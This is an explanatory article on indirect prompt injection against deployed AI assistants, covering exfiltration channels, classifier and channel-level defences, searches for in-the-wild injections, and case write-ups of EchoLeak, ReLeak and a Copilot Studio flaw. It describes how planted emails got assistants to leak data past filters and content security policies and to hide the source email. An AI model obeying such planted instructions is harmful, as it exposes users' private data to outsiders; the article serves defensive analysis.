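# What data leaks from deployed AI assistants show about models' resistance to prompt injection

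## How can an AI assistant be made to leak data, and what is meant to stop it?

AI assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs built around a large language model, a system that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment at a time. Their makers have connected them to mailboxes, calendars, shared documents and the web so that they can answer a user's questions from her own files. Anyone who can put text where the assistant will read it, such as in an email, can include instructions that the model may follow. Text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. The injection is indirect when the text is in content that the model reads for a user, rather than in what the user typed. One of the most widely reported results is exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone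 who has no right to it.

Researchers have demonstrated such leaks in working products since 2023. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", listed seventeen reports, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. He wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. Vendors also train their models to resist planted instructions and put filters in front of them, so the need to block these routes may suggest that the training and filters don't work well. Whether that criticism is fair depends on how a leak works and where a defence can interrupt it.

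### A summary of the morning's mail

In an invented example, Dana, who runs the office of a small firm, asks the assistant in her mail program to summarise the fourteen messages that came in overnight. One is from a stranger and reads mostly like a supplier's notice, but a paragraph near the end instructs software to find the letter about Dana's salary and send the figure to an outside website. Dana doesn't see this paragraph because she asked for a summary to avoid opening the messages herself.

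The stranger needed only Dana's email address. As Willison observes, an inbox is a perfect source of untrusted content because an attacker can send email to it.

The leak can be stopped at several points from here. Before the model receives the message, other software can scan it and drop anything that looks like a planted instruction. If the message gets through, the model may treat the paragraph as more text to summarise or as an order. If it treats it as an order, it can easily find the salary letter, since it has the same access to the mailbox as Dana. The figure must then reach the stranger. It could get out through the answer on Dana's screen, if the answer contains a picture or link that points to the stranger's website, but the software that displays the answer can remove the picture or link. It could also get out through a tool, a function that lets the assistant open web pages or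 send messages itself, but the software that runs the tool can block the connection. Tools matter more each year. Microsoft (2026) notes that Microsoft 365 Copilot can now draft and send email, create documents and update calendar entries.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how loading an image can leak a salary from a mailbox. When a browser loads something from a website, it sends the requested address to the site, and websites commonly log those requests. The address can also contain private data, so requesting it sends that data to the site. This can happen in the background. Attacks in which the victim does nothing unusual are called zero-click, and those in which she only follows one link are called one-click.

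In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft lists images, clickable links and tool calls among the known ways to leak data. It also lists covert channels, in which an outsider learns a little from a visible side effect of a tool. Because such channels exist, nobody can be sure the list is complete.

### Why the model can't just ignore the stranger

The mail program can distinguish the words Dana typed from those that came from outside, but the model receives them all together. As Willison puts it, everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments on which a model operates. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes user commands and untrusted documents as sharing one context window, the stretch of text a model can take into account, and both are in ordinary language.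 Developers can put labels and dividers between them, which the survey considers useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers cured this by sending the database its command and its data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests a similar cure is coming. A language model has no separate channels for commands and data. He writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy, a component that an outsider without privileges can manipulate into using its own. He thinks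 it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure the weakness.

Still, chat software does tag each stretch of text with a role (system, user, tool output and so on), and a model might in principle learn to treat text according to its tag. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this on four openly available models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and trained them on identical passages under different tags so that the probes could learn only the tag's effect. Then they relabelled real user messages as tool output, which put the messages in roughly the same position as the stranger's paragraph in Dana's mailbox. The probes still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text was a user's. The models treated text that sounded like a user's as a user's, largely regardless of its tag.

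The same team then ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent (an assistant that acts through tools) send out a private file. They kept the command the same and changed only the framing around it. The success rate rose from 2% among attempts whose text scored least like a user's on the probes to 70% among those that scored most like a user's. Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist injection mainly by recognising familiar attacks, rather than by keeping track of who wrote what. The probes covered only mid-sized models, and the largest commercial ones may do better. But if the finding holds for them even in part, whether Dana's salary leaks depends partly on how the stranger words the injected text.

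Perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't prevent all harm either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls most present methods of separating them best-effort heuristics, and points out that false data can do harm without containing any instruction, for example by ending up in the details of a tool request. A message that merely gave a wrong contact address could cause one of Dana's replies to go to that address.

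### Three conditions for a leak

Willison's "lethal trifecta" lists the three things an assistant must have before an attacker can steal its user's data this way: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Dana's assistant has all three. If it read only public web pages, it could still follow the planted paragraph, but it would have no private data to leak. If it read only documents Dana had written herself, it would never encounter the paragraph. If it had no way to send data out, the figure would stay on Dana's own screen.

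A mailbox meets two of the conditions by itself, because it holds private messages and accepts mail from anybody. A company can hardly remove either and still offer a mail assistant. The remaining condition is a way to send data out, which Willison (2026) considers by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the assistant much less useful.

Another defence is to restrict the assistant's access to private data. David C reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant would then lose access to the salary letter while it read the stranger's email. The rule is attractively simple, as he says, but it is hard to reconcile with Dana's request for one summary of a mailbox full of other people's messages.

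### Defences that depend on judgement

A model-level defence depends on how a model judges text. The model may be the assistant's own or a second one used as a guard.

One such guard is an injection classifier, a separate model that scans text for planted instructions. Microsoft sells one as Prompt Shields. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that filter emails and files before Gemini answers a question about them. In Dana's case, a classifier would, with luck, remove the stranger's message before it reached the assistant's model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective attacks are hard for such filters to catch because they now resemble a con artist's tricks. Detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Classifiers also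 sometimes block legitimate work, according to Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*.

Some defenses leave untrusted text in place but mark it. The software adds signals around or inside the text and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it. Microsoft calls its version Spotlighting. Google surrounds the text with reminders to the model to stick to the user's task.

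Instruction-hierarchy training is meant to build the same distinction into the model. It teaches the model to rank instructions by source, with the system's own rules at the top, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and tool output at the bottom. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed this training and compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges. If the hierarchy worked, the model would treat the stranger's paragraph as tool output and follow Dana's request for a summary instead.

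The last defence is refusal, in which the assistant declines to carry out an instruction it has read. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training causes the model to refuse. Refusal overlaps with the instruction hierarchy. If Dana's assistant ignores the paragraph, an outside observer usually can't tell whether the model ranked the instruction low, recognised the trick, or refused to disclose a salary.

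### Defences that close the way out

A channel-level defence is a fixed rule in the software around the model that limits what the assistant can display, fetch or send, regardless of the model's output.

The oldest of these is the content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load images and other resources. The browser enforces it, and no AI is involved. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3*, the web standard for it, cites protection against malicious scripts as a typical use. If the page that shows Dana's summary has a policy listing only the vendor's servers, her browser will not load a picture from the stranger's site, whatever the stranger wrote.

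Link removal works one step earlier, when software strips images or links from the answer before displaying it. Google states that Gemini does not display external images, and that EchoLeak, the leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, therefore could not have worked against it. Google's rule for ordinary links is looser. It removes those that its Safe Browsing service rates as suspicious, so the protection depends on those ratings being correct.

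An allowlist blocks every destination except those it lists. OpenAI points out that many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a permitted address and end at a forbidden one. OpenAI instead lets ChatGPT fetch an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address made up to carry Dana's salary would fail this test, and ChatGPT would either try another source or show a warning.

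A network block prevents an assistant's tools from connecting to the outside network. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting under which browsing uses only stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Users who turn it on lose live web access, images in responses, agent mode and other features.

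User confirmation differs from the other fixed rules because its outcome depends on a person, and people get bored. The software stops before a risky step and asks the user to approve it. Copilot in Outlook, for example, will draft a message, but Dana has to approve it and press send. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. An automated check, itself a model-level defence, blocked 89% of the same commands. In this test, a model's judgement did far better than a rule that leaves the decision to a person, although the testers were working on someone else's code in a practice environment, and Dana might take more care with her own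 salary.

### A probability or a rule

Microsoft calls the two families of defence probabilistic and deterministic. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed, while a deterministic one guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the system contains unpredictable parts such as a language model. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but concedes that they often aren't available. For example, deterministic detection of planted instructions remains an unsolved research problem.

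The difference matters because an attacker can try again. One attack on ChatGPT that researchers reported in 2025, which also began with an email, worked 50% of the time in testing, according to OpenAI. That rate applies to one wording of the attack and one request from the user, and changing either changes the rate. If a much better defence stopped 95% of attempts, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in a test that make the model do what the attacker wants) would be 5%. The chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts got through would then be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent. Resending a text that has already failed probably gains less than the formula suggests, while an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises to get past the defence, gains more. This is roughly why Willison considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

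An attacker's wording makes no difference to a content security policy, because the browser only compares an address with a list. The rule itself can still be flawed. It may be incomplete, blocking images but not links, or links but not the tool that sends email. Or it may be badly built, like an allowlist that checks only the first stop of a forwarded request. Such gaps can do as much damage as a model that is easily fooled, but an engineer who finds one can close it, and it then stays closed however the attack is phrased. Retraining a classifier on a past attack only improves the odds of stopping the next one.

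Blocking the routes by which data can leave also does not prevent prompt injection. Willison notes, citing OpenAI's help page, that Lockdown Mode does not keep planted text out of what ChatGPT reads, and that such text can still distort an answer. Dana's summary might therefore be wrong even though her salary would be safe.

For these reasons, the large vendors use both families together and say fairly openly that they don't trust the model alone. Microsoft tells developers to design their systems assuming that some attacks will succeed. Adam Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

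### What to ask of each leak

A published leak is poor evidence of how well any single defence works, because several were usually running at once. Researchers also publish the attacks that worked and seldom the ones that failed, so even many incidents can't show how often a defence stops an attack. Incidents can still show how a defence failed and what the vendor relied on afterwards.

To judge what a leak shows about a model's resistance to prompt injection, we need to know which model-level defence the vendor had documented for that product at the time. If there was none, the leak is not evidence that such defences are weak. We also need to know what the defence did when the planted text arrived, because a classifier that never flagged the message is a different finding from a model that refused nine times and complied on the tenth. Finally, we need to know whether the fix changed the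 model, the filter, or the route by which the data left.

Gavish explains that Google can update its deterministic defences by changing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. A vendor that blocks images within days of a report may have chosen the quickest fix, and may retrain the model later without announcing it. On its own, then, blocking the route by which data leaked is weak evidence that the model resists prompt injection poorly. The evidence is much stronger if the planted text had already passed a defence that the vendor had documented.

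## Have criminals used these attacks, or only researchers?

Some criminals have planted instructions for AI systems on live websites, and others advertise tools for doing so. But as of December 2026, there appear to be no publicly documented cases in which planted text made a major chat or office assistant send a real user's private data to a thief. Almost everything outsiders know about how the defences perform in real products comes from researchers attacking their own accounts.

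### Demonstrations, planted text and thefts

News reports use the word "attack" for three different events. The first is a demonstration, in which a researcher emails malicious instructions to a mailbox she owns and watches a made-up salary arrive on a server she also owns. The product and its defences are real, but there is no victim. The second is the discovery of an instruction that someone has planted on a live web page or in a real email. Usually nobody knows whether an assistant has ever obeyed it. The third is a confirmed theft, which requires evidence that a real user's data reached someone with no right to it.

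Public lists of incidents often mix criminal attacks with researchers' demonstrations. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated entries. One entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, concerns flaws that the firm Capsule Security found in Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce, two platforms for building business assistants. It classes them as an incident with realised harm because the flaws "were exploited in practice", although the findings were Capsule's own research. Another entry, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, infers "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm" from a demonstration by the security firm Varonis. An academic paper, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), also analyses thirty-six "studies and real-world incidents"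 but elsewhere calls all thirty-six incidents. The mixture matters little for the paper's aim of tracing how attacks have grown more elaborate, but it makes the list unsuitable for counting victims.

The closest case to a confirmed theft by prompt injection is the 2025 attack through Nx, a set of tools for programmers. Criminals stole real data, but their malware was already running on victims' computers and instructed the coding assistants there directly, so they didn't need to plant text in an email or web page.

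A stranger case came to light in December 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese cloud company said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. It had used the prompts to counter abuse of its services. This is probably the closest that planted text has come to real users' data, and a large company planted it, not a criminal. The prompts could obtain data only if an agent complied, however.

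### What the 2026 searches found

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports the largest academic search for these attacks. The team searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and added matches from two services that scan servers on the internet. Many of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The team checked the matches, partly in groups of similar text, and confirmed 15,387 as real instructions to AI systems, on 11,722 pages.

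Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to extract data. Nine of those targeted the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and four targeted other secrets. Almost 8,900 were meant to spoil the AI system's output, for instance by demanding random numbers, and about 4,100 were instructions not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text. Much of the prompt injection on the public web therefore comes from site owners who want to keep AI systems away from their content.

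These texts also worked poorly. When Khodayari and colleagues had models summarise pages containing a sample of them, the commercial models followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 runs. That is weak evidence about Dana's assistant, because the models in this trial had no mailbox or tools and hardly any of the texts were attempts at theft.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a similar search, which used monthly Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Software picked out pages containing known injection phrases, Gemini sorted them by apparent intent, and people checked the results. Google found a small number of attempts at data theft, mostly crude, and its example was a site owner's experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November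 2025 but gave no absolute counts, so the increase could be dozens of cases or thousands.

Both searches covered large samples, but they share important blind spots. Neither covered email, which the stranger used to reach Dana's mailbox. Common Crawl omits most social media and anything behind a login. Searching for known phrases misses attacks that are worded differently, and a website can show planted text only to AI agents, so an ordinary crawler never receives it. A competent thief would have good reason to use unfamiliar wording and hide the text from crawlers. The searches are therefore more likely to find pranksters and protesters than the people who would worry Dana most.

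In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the company's monitoring data to describe twelve cases of prompt injection on live websites. One, in the footer of what looks like a personal site, sought sensitive information. The most common aim across the monitoring data was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%), but Unit 42 doesn't give the number of cases behind these percentages.

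Unit 42's most serious find was a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to persuade AI reviewers to approve it. Unit 42 presents this as the first real-world bypass of an AI ad review, but also says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad checker. It rates severity by what the attacker wanted because it can seldom see what worked, so an instruction to delete a database is rated critical even if no model ever obeyed it.

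Other finds look more clearly criminal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler documented. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten planted texts that another firm, Forcepoint, found. Their aims included fraud, deleting data and stealing the keys that programs use as passwords. Google found text on web pages but didn't establish that any production system had read and obeyed it. Freestone (2026) therefore goes too far in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* by taking the Google and Forcepoint reports to mean that the attack is "now being executed against production AI systems".

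The best-documented organised use is advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on memory poisoning, which means planting text in an assistant's stored memory so that it affects later conversations. Over 60 days, its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The links open the user's assistant with a request already filled in, typically to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source. Every company was a real business, and one sold security products. No private data left anyone's account, but the companies had a motive and free, ready-made tools, and they plainly thought it acceptable to plant text in a customer's assistant.

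Criminals have also begun to advertise tools for these attacks. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described advertisements on closed forums for software that generates emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing planted instructions, from about $150 a month. Some of the samples are meant to send files or financial data to an outsider. The advertisements show that people hope to sell these tools, but they don't show that anyone has used them. Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls the methods "still experimental" and doubts that an assistant would process one of the PDF samples as intended. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the story in August, but it cites Proofpoint and so isn't independent evidence.

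Few thefts are known, even though researchers have been publishing working methods since 2023. Proofpoint speculates that criminals have no strong reason to change their habits while deceiving people is still profitable. Google's explanation is that these attacks used to seem exotic and difficult, and even a compromised assistant often couldn't reliably do what the attacker wanted. Both companies expect this to change. Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed.

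### Would anyone notice a theft?

When a leak becomes public, the vendor or the finder often says there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. Microsoft, for instance, said that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Such a statement from a finder means little more than that he hasn't heard of a victim, because he can't see into other customers' accounts. A vendor may have searched full logs and found nothing, or may never have kept logs that would show a theft, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

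An investigator who wanted to know whether the stranger had stolen Dana's salary would need the email as the assistant received it, the assistant's answer and tool calls, and a record of the request that carried the figure out, with some way to match them to one conversation. The outgoing request may be the hardest to get. If the salary left through an image in the answer, Dana's own browser made the request, and the vendor's servers may have no record of it. The receiving server would have one, but that server belongs to the thief. Complete logs would also contain a lot of Dana's private mail, which gives the vendor a good reason not to keep them long. Dana wouldn't complain either, because she saw only a normal summary.

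Microsoft advises companies to check for memory poisoning by searching emails and Teams messages for links that open an AI assistant with suspicious words in the prompt. Companies that use Microsoft's Safe Links service can also see who clicked. The search reaches back at most 30 days, so a company that learns of a flaw three months after an attack won't find the attack this way. A recorded click shows that someone may have opened the prompt, but not what the assistant did next, and a zero-click attack leaves no click to record. One tool that Proofpoint saw advertised tells the assistant to delete the planted text afterwards, which could also remove the investigator's first piece of evidence.

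Decoys can reveal thefts even where logs are missing. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos submitted about two million prompts to AI services, each containing unique web addresses and decoy passwords. Strangers then visited the addresses and used the passwords, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, in the newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026). Attackers had stolen the prompts from three companies that host AI models, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The thefts didn't involve prompt injection, but they lasted for months, and for much of that time a customer could truthfully have said that there was no evidence of any. A company could similarly put a decoy salary letter in a mailbox. If a thief tried to use what was in it, the company would learn of the theft,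 however the letter got out.

The count of zero cases is decent evidence against mass theft through assistants, which would probably have surfaced by now through stolen data on sale or victims comparing notes. It is weak evidence against a few careful thefts from chosen targets, which might not have surfaced.

### Fixes that nobody describes

An assistant such as Copilot or Claude runs mostly on its maker's servers, so the maker can change it overnight without customers installing anything or learning what changed. Microsoft's report on memory poisoning, a typical example, says that in several cases, behaviours others had reported no longer occur. It lists filters for known injection patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, controls over memory, and continuous monitoring, but doesn't say which defence stopped which behaviour.

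Willison (2026) describes an attack in which researchers used Claude's web-fetching tool to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded with a channel-level fix, removing the tool's ability to follow links in pages it had fetched. It may also have retrained the model or adjusted a filter in the same weeks, but an outsider wouldn't know. Anthropic told the researchers that it had already found the flaw internally, and it paid them no bounty. So a vendor can know about a way to leak data for some time without it appearing in the public record.

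A product's defences may also change between a researcher's report and her retest, even if nobody is working on the attack she reported. Gavish, for example, describes Google's approach to defending Workspace as continuous.

The assistant's behaviour after the fix can sometimes show which change stopped the attack. If the assistant still tries to load an image from the attacker's website and the surrounding software blocks it, the model is still following the injected instructions and the software's new rule stopped the attack. If the assistant no longer tries, the reason could be a better model, a new filter, or a filter that recognises only the published text of the attack. The person who found the attack can't distinguish between these explanations by repeating it, but the vendor could by turning off the new rule in a test system and running both the original attack and new variants of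 it.

### What a list of successes can prove

One successful demonstration proves that someone could beat the defence in that product on that date. This is enough to disprove a claim that the defence makes a leak impossible. But everyone expects a classifier or a trained model to fail sometimes, so it is more useful to know how often it fails.

The number of published leaks is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the share of successes that someone publishes. Suppose a product has 12 published leaks and researchers publish half of their successes, so 24 attempts succeeded. The attack success rate was 10% if they made 240 attempts, but 0.001% if they made 2.4 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer for any of the major assistants. A popular product also attracts more attempts, so it can have the most published leaks even if its defences are the best.

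The share of successful attacks that become public is just as uncertain. Bug bounties and conferences both favor attacks that work over attempts that fail. Many people who find flaws also sell protection against them; Unit 42 ends its article by recommending its employer's products. This is a reason to doubt their claims about how serious a flaw is more than their demonstrations of it, since an AI vendor that issues a fix has usually confirmed that the flaw was real. AI vendors have the opposite incentive, to keep quiet about flaws they find themselves, and there is no reason to think that these biases cancel out.

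Records of failed attacks exist, but they are rare. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited the public to email an assistant and make it reveal a secret file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and had a short list of added rules against revealing the file or obeying instructions in emails. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some of them quite sophisticated, and the secret never leaked. If the emails had been independent attempts, zero leaks in 6,000 would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence.

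They weren't independent, however. One person sent twenty variations in four minutes. After about 500 emails, the assistant noted in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. It also treated emails with more suspicion when several obvious attacks arrived together, until Irarrázaval made it process each email separately. He had told it not to reply to emails, although it could, so attackers had to overcome that instruction too. The experiment is good evidence that a well-trained model can resist attacks from many motivated amateurs. Dana's assistant has a harder job because it has to answer her and has no warning that one of this morning's fourteen messages is an attack.

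## Did injection classifiers stop the attacks on Microsoft's Copilot?

They didn't in the cases that became public. In EchoLeak, disclosed in 2025, a planted email got past the classifier that protects Microsoft 365 Copilot. The same researchers got past it again in 2026 with three leaks they named ReLeak. In an attack on an assistant built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software flagged the planted text as suspicious, but the data still leaked. Classifiers do catch many attacks, though. In a public contest that Microsoft helped run, its classifier detected 43% to 68% of the attacks that worked on the model, depending on the classifier version and contest round.

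### What the classifiers read

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a "cross-prompt injection attack", or XPIA. Copilot's XPIA classifier scans incoming text before the model receives it. Microsoft publishes more about Prompt Shields, the classifier it sells to developers who build their own assistants, than about this classifier. The two do the same job, but results for one may not hold exactly for the other.

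According to Microsoft's documentation, Prompt Shields has two parts. One scans the user's prompts for attempts to bypass the model's rules. The other, which is the part that would matter to Dana, scans documents, emails and web pages for instructions from third parties. It can run when the user's request arrives and again when a tool returns text, so it can check an email that the assistant fetches during a task.

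Prompt Shields can detect an attack without blocking it. For each request, it reports separately whether it detected an attack and whether it blocked the text. The developer chooses between blocking and "annotating", which lets the text through with a warning attached. Microsoft suggests that developers who get too many false alarms switch to annotating and consider exempting trusted sources from the scan. Both are sensible ways to keep a product usable, but they can let attacks through.

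False alarms are hard to avoid because work emails are full of instructions. The documentation's example of a document attack is a request to publish an announcement on the company's blog. A manager might well send a colleague the same sentence. It is an attack only because of who wrote it and whom it is meant for, and a classifier that reads only the text has little evidence of either.

Spotlighting marks untrusted text for the model in one of three ways. The software can put markers at the start and end of the text, insert a special character throughout it, or re-encode all of it in a form that the model can still read but that looks nothing like a user's request. Prompt Shields offers the last of these as a preview, but it is off by default, so turning on Prompt Shields does not turn on Spotlighting. Re-encoding makes documents longer, which raises costs and can push large ones past the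 input limit. The assistant also sometimes mentions the encoding to users who never asked about it.

### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft makes only modest claims for the probabilistic layers in its July 2025 account of its defences. It says that careful system prompts and Spotlighting make an injection less likely to work, and that Prompt Shields detects several types of attack. Microsoft trains Prompt Shields on known techniques in multiple languages and keeps updating it, but accepts that some injections may evade all of these layers.

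Microsoft makes stronger claims for the deterministic layers. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that data could leak through an image, Microsoft blocked that technique outright. It says it also looks for variants of any reported flaw, and that it later blocked certain untrusted links. Access controls are another deterministic layer, since a company can label files so that Copilot can't summarise them. Microsoft compares this approach to ordinary software security, in which engineers assume that some bugs will remain and make them hard to exploit.

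Microsoft therefore says that it designs systems so that an injection can succeed without affecting customers' security, an approach that "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". The leaks can be used to check this claim. The design has worked if a planted email gets past the classifier and a fixed rule then stops it, but has failed if the data reaches an outsider.

### EchoLeak

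Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, reported the EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Copilot answers a question by retrieving relevant emails and files and giving them to the model with the question. An outsider's email could therefore reach the model when an employee asked Copilot about a related subject, even if the employee had never opened the email or clicked on anything.

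The email got past the first defence, the XPIA classifier. Ravia says this was easy because the instructions read as if they were meant for the employee. He adds that classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real injections are scarce, and that such an email is inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect.

The model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4, then followed the instructions and put sensitive information into a web address in its answer. Copilot's software removes external links from answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write one. The team next used an image, which a browser loads without a click, but the content security policy blocked the request to their server. However, the policy allowed requests to a long list of Microsoft's own services, and the team found one that would fetch an outside address for them, so the data still left even though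 the browser enforced the policy correctly. The team also got Copilot to leave the email out of the sources it normally names, so the employee would have had no sign of what had happened.

The classifier was the only defence that failed by misclassifying an input. The link filter had an incomplete rule, and the content security policy allowed a service that would make requests on anyone's behalf. EchoLeak is therefore evidence against Microsoft's fixed rules at least as much as against its classifier. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, so sending data out through a link or image was a known technique.

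According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft made a first set of changes by April and completed the fix on its servers in May, and the public disclosure followed on 11 June. Copilot thus remained open to some form of the attack for about four months after the report. The paper mentions two changes. Copilot began to strip the overlooked kinds of link and image from external content, and the patches reportedly let companies restrict its use of outside messages. Both are fixed rules, although Microsoft may also have updated the classifier.

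### ReLeak

Cato Networks, another security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team, now called Cato AI Labs, returned to Copilot. On 3 December 2026 it published three more zero-click leaks, each of which began with an email that the victim never opened. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Microsoft's injection protections blocked none of the three, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot did not carry out direct instructions from an email but could be fooled by instructions that resembled legitimate requests. Ravia had described much the same weakness a year and a half earlier.

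The leaks differed in how the data got out. In one, Copilot put the data into an image's address, and when the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing service passed the request to an outside server. SearchLeak, covered in June in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026), used a similar route but needed a click.

In another attack, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's own background processing followed the link. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"), reports that in tests the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Closing the chat would therefore not have stopped the leak.

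The remaining leak went through Copilot's code interpreter, a sandbox in which the assistant runs small programs. The team got data out of the sandbox, although Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves such sandboxes.

| Route out | Flaw | Severity on the ten-point CVSS scale | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 8.6, raised from 7.4 | 17 September 2026 |
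| Generated file | CVE-2026-124132 | Not publicly confirmed | 11 November 2026 |
| Displayed image | CVE-2026-124115 | Not publicly confirmed | 15 November 2026 |

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft therefore took four to seven weeks to fix the sandbox flaw, which it rated Critical, and twelve to sixteen weeks to fix each of the others. Cato knew of no affected customers.

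The press reports don't explain how any of the fixes works, but the dates give some evidence. All three leaks started in the same way, so a change that reliably made Copilot disregard the planted email would have ended them all at once. Microsoft fixed the sandbox in September, but the other two routes stayed open for almost two more months. The September fix, at least, probably closed a route without removing the underlying weakness. The November fixes came only four days apart, so their dates are weaker evidence.

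Faisal quotes the finders as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in saying this. But it is right about the result, since a stranger's email could still direct Copilot to send out a company's data. It is less clear whether such an email had become harder to write. Antipov says the team used AI agents to write tests, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Perhaps the classifier had improved so much that people could no longer beat it without this help, or perhaps the agents just saved the team tedious work. Knowing how many attempts failed would help settle this.

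By 2026, Copilot could also create files and run code, and each ability created a new way for data to leak. Even if classifiers missed the same share of attacks as in 2025, the emails that got past them could do more harm.

### A warning that stopped nothing

In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed a Copilot Studio flaw, CVE-2026-21520. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), Capsule's researchers wrote instructions into the comment field of a public form. The agent that processed the form looked up customer records and emailed them to an outside address. Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. Its severity score was 7.5, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak.

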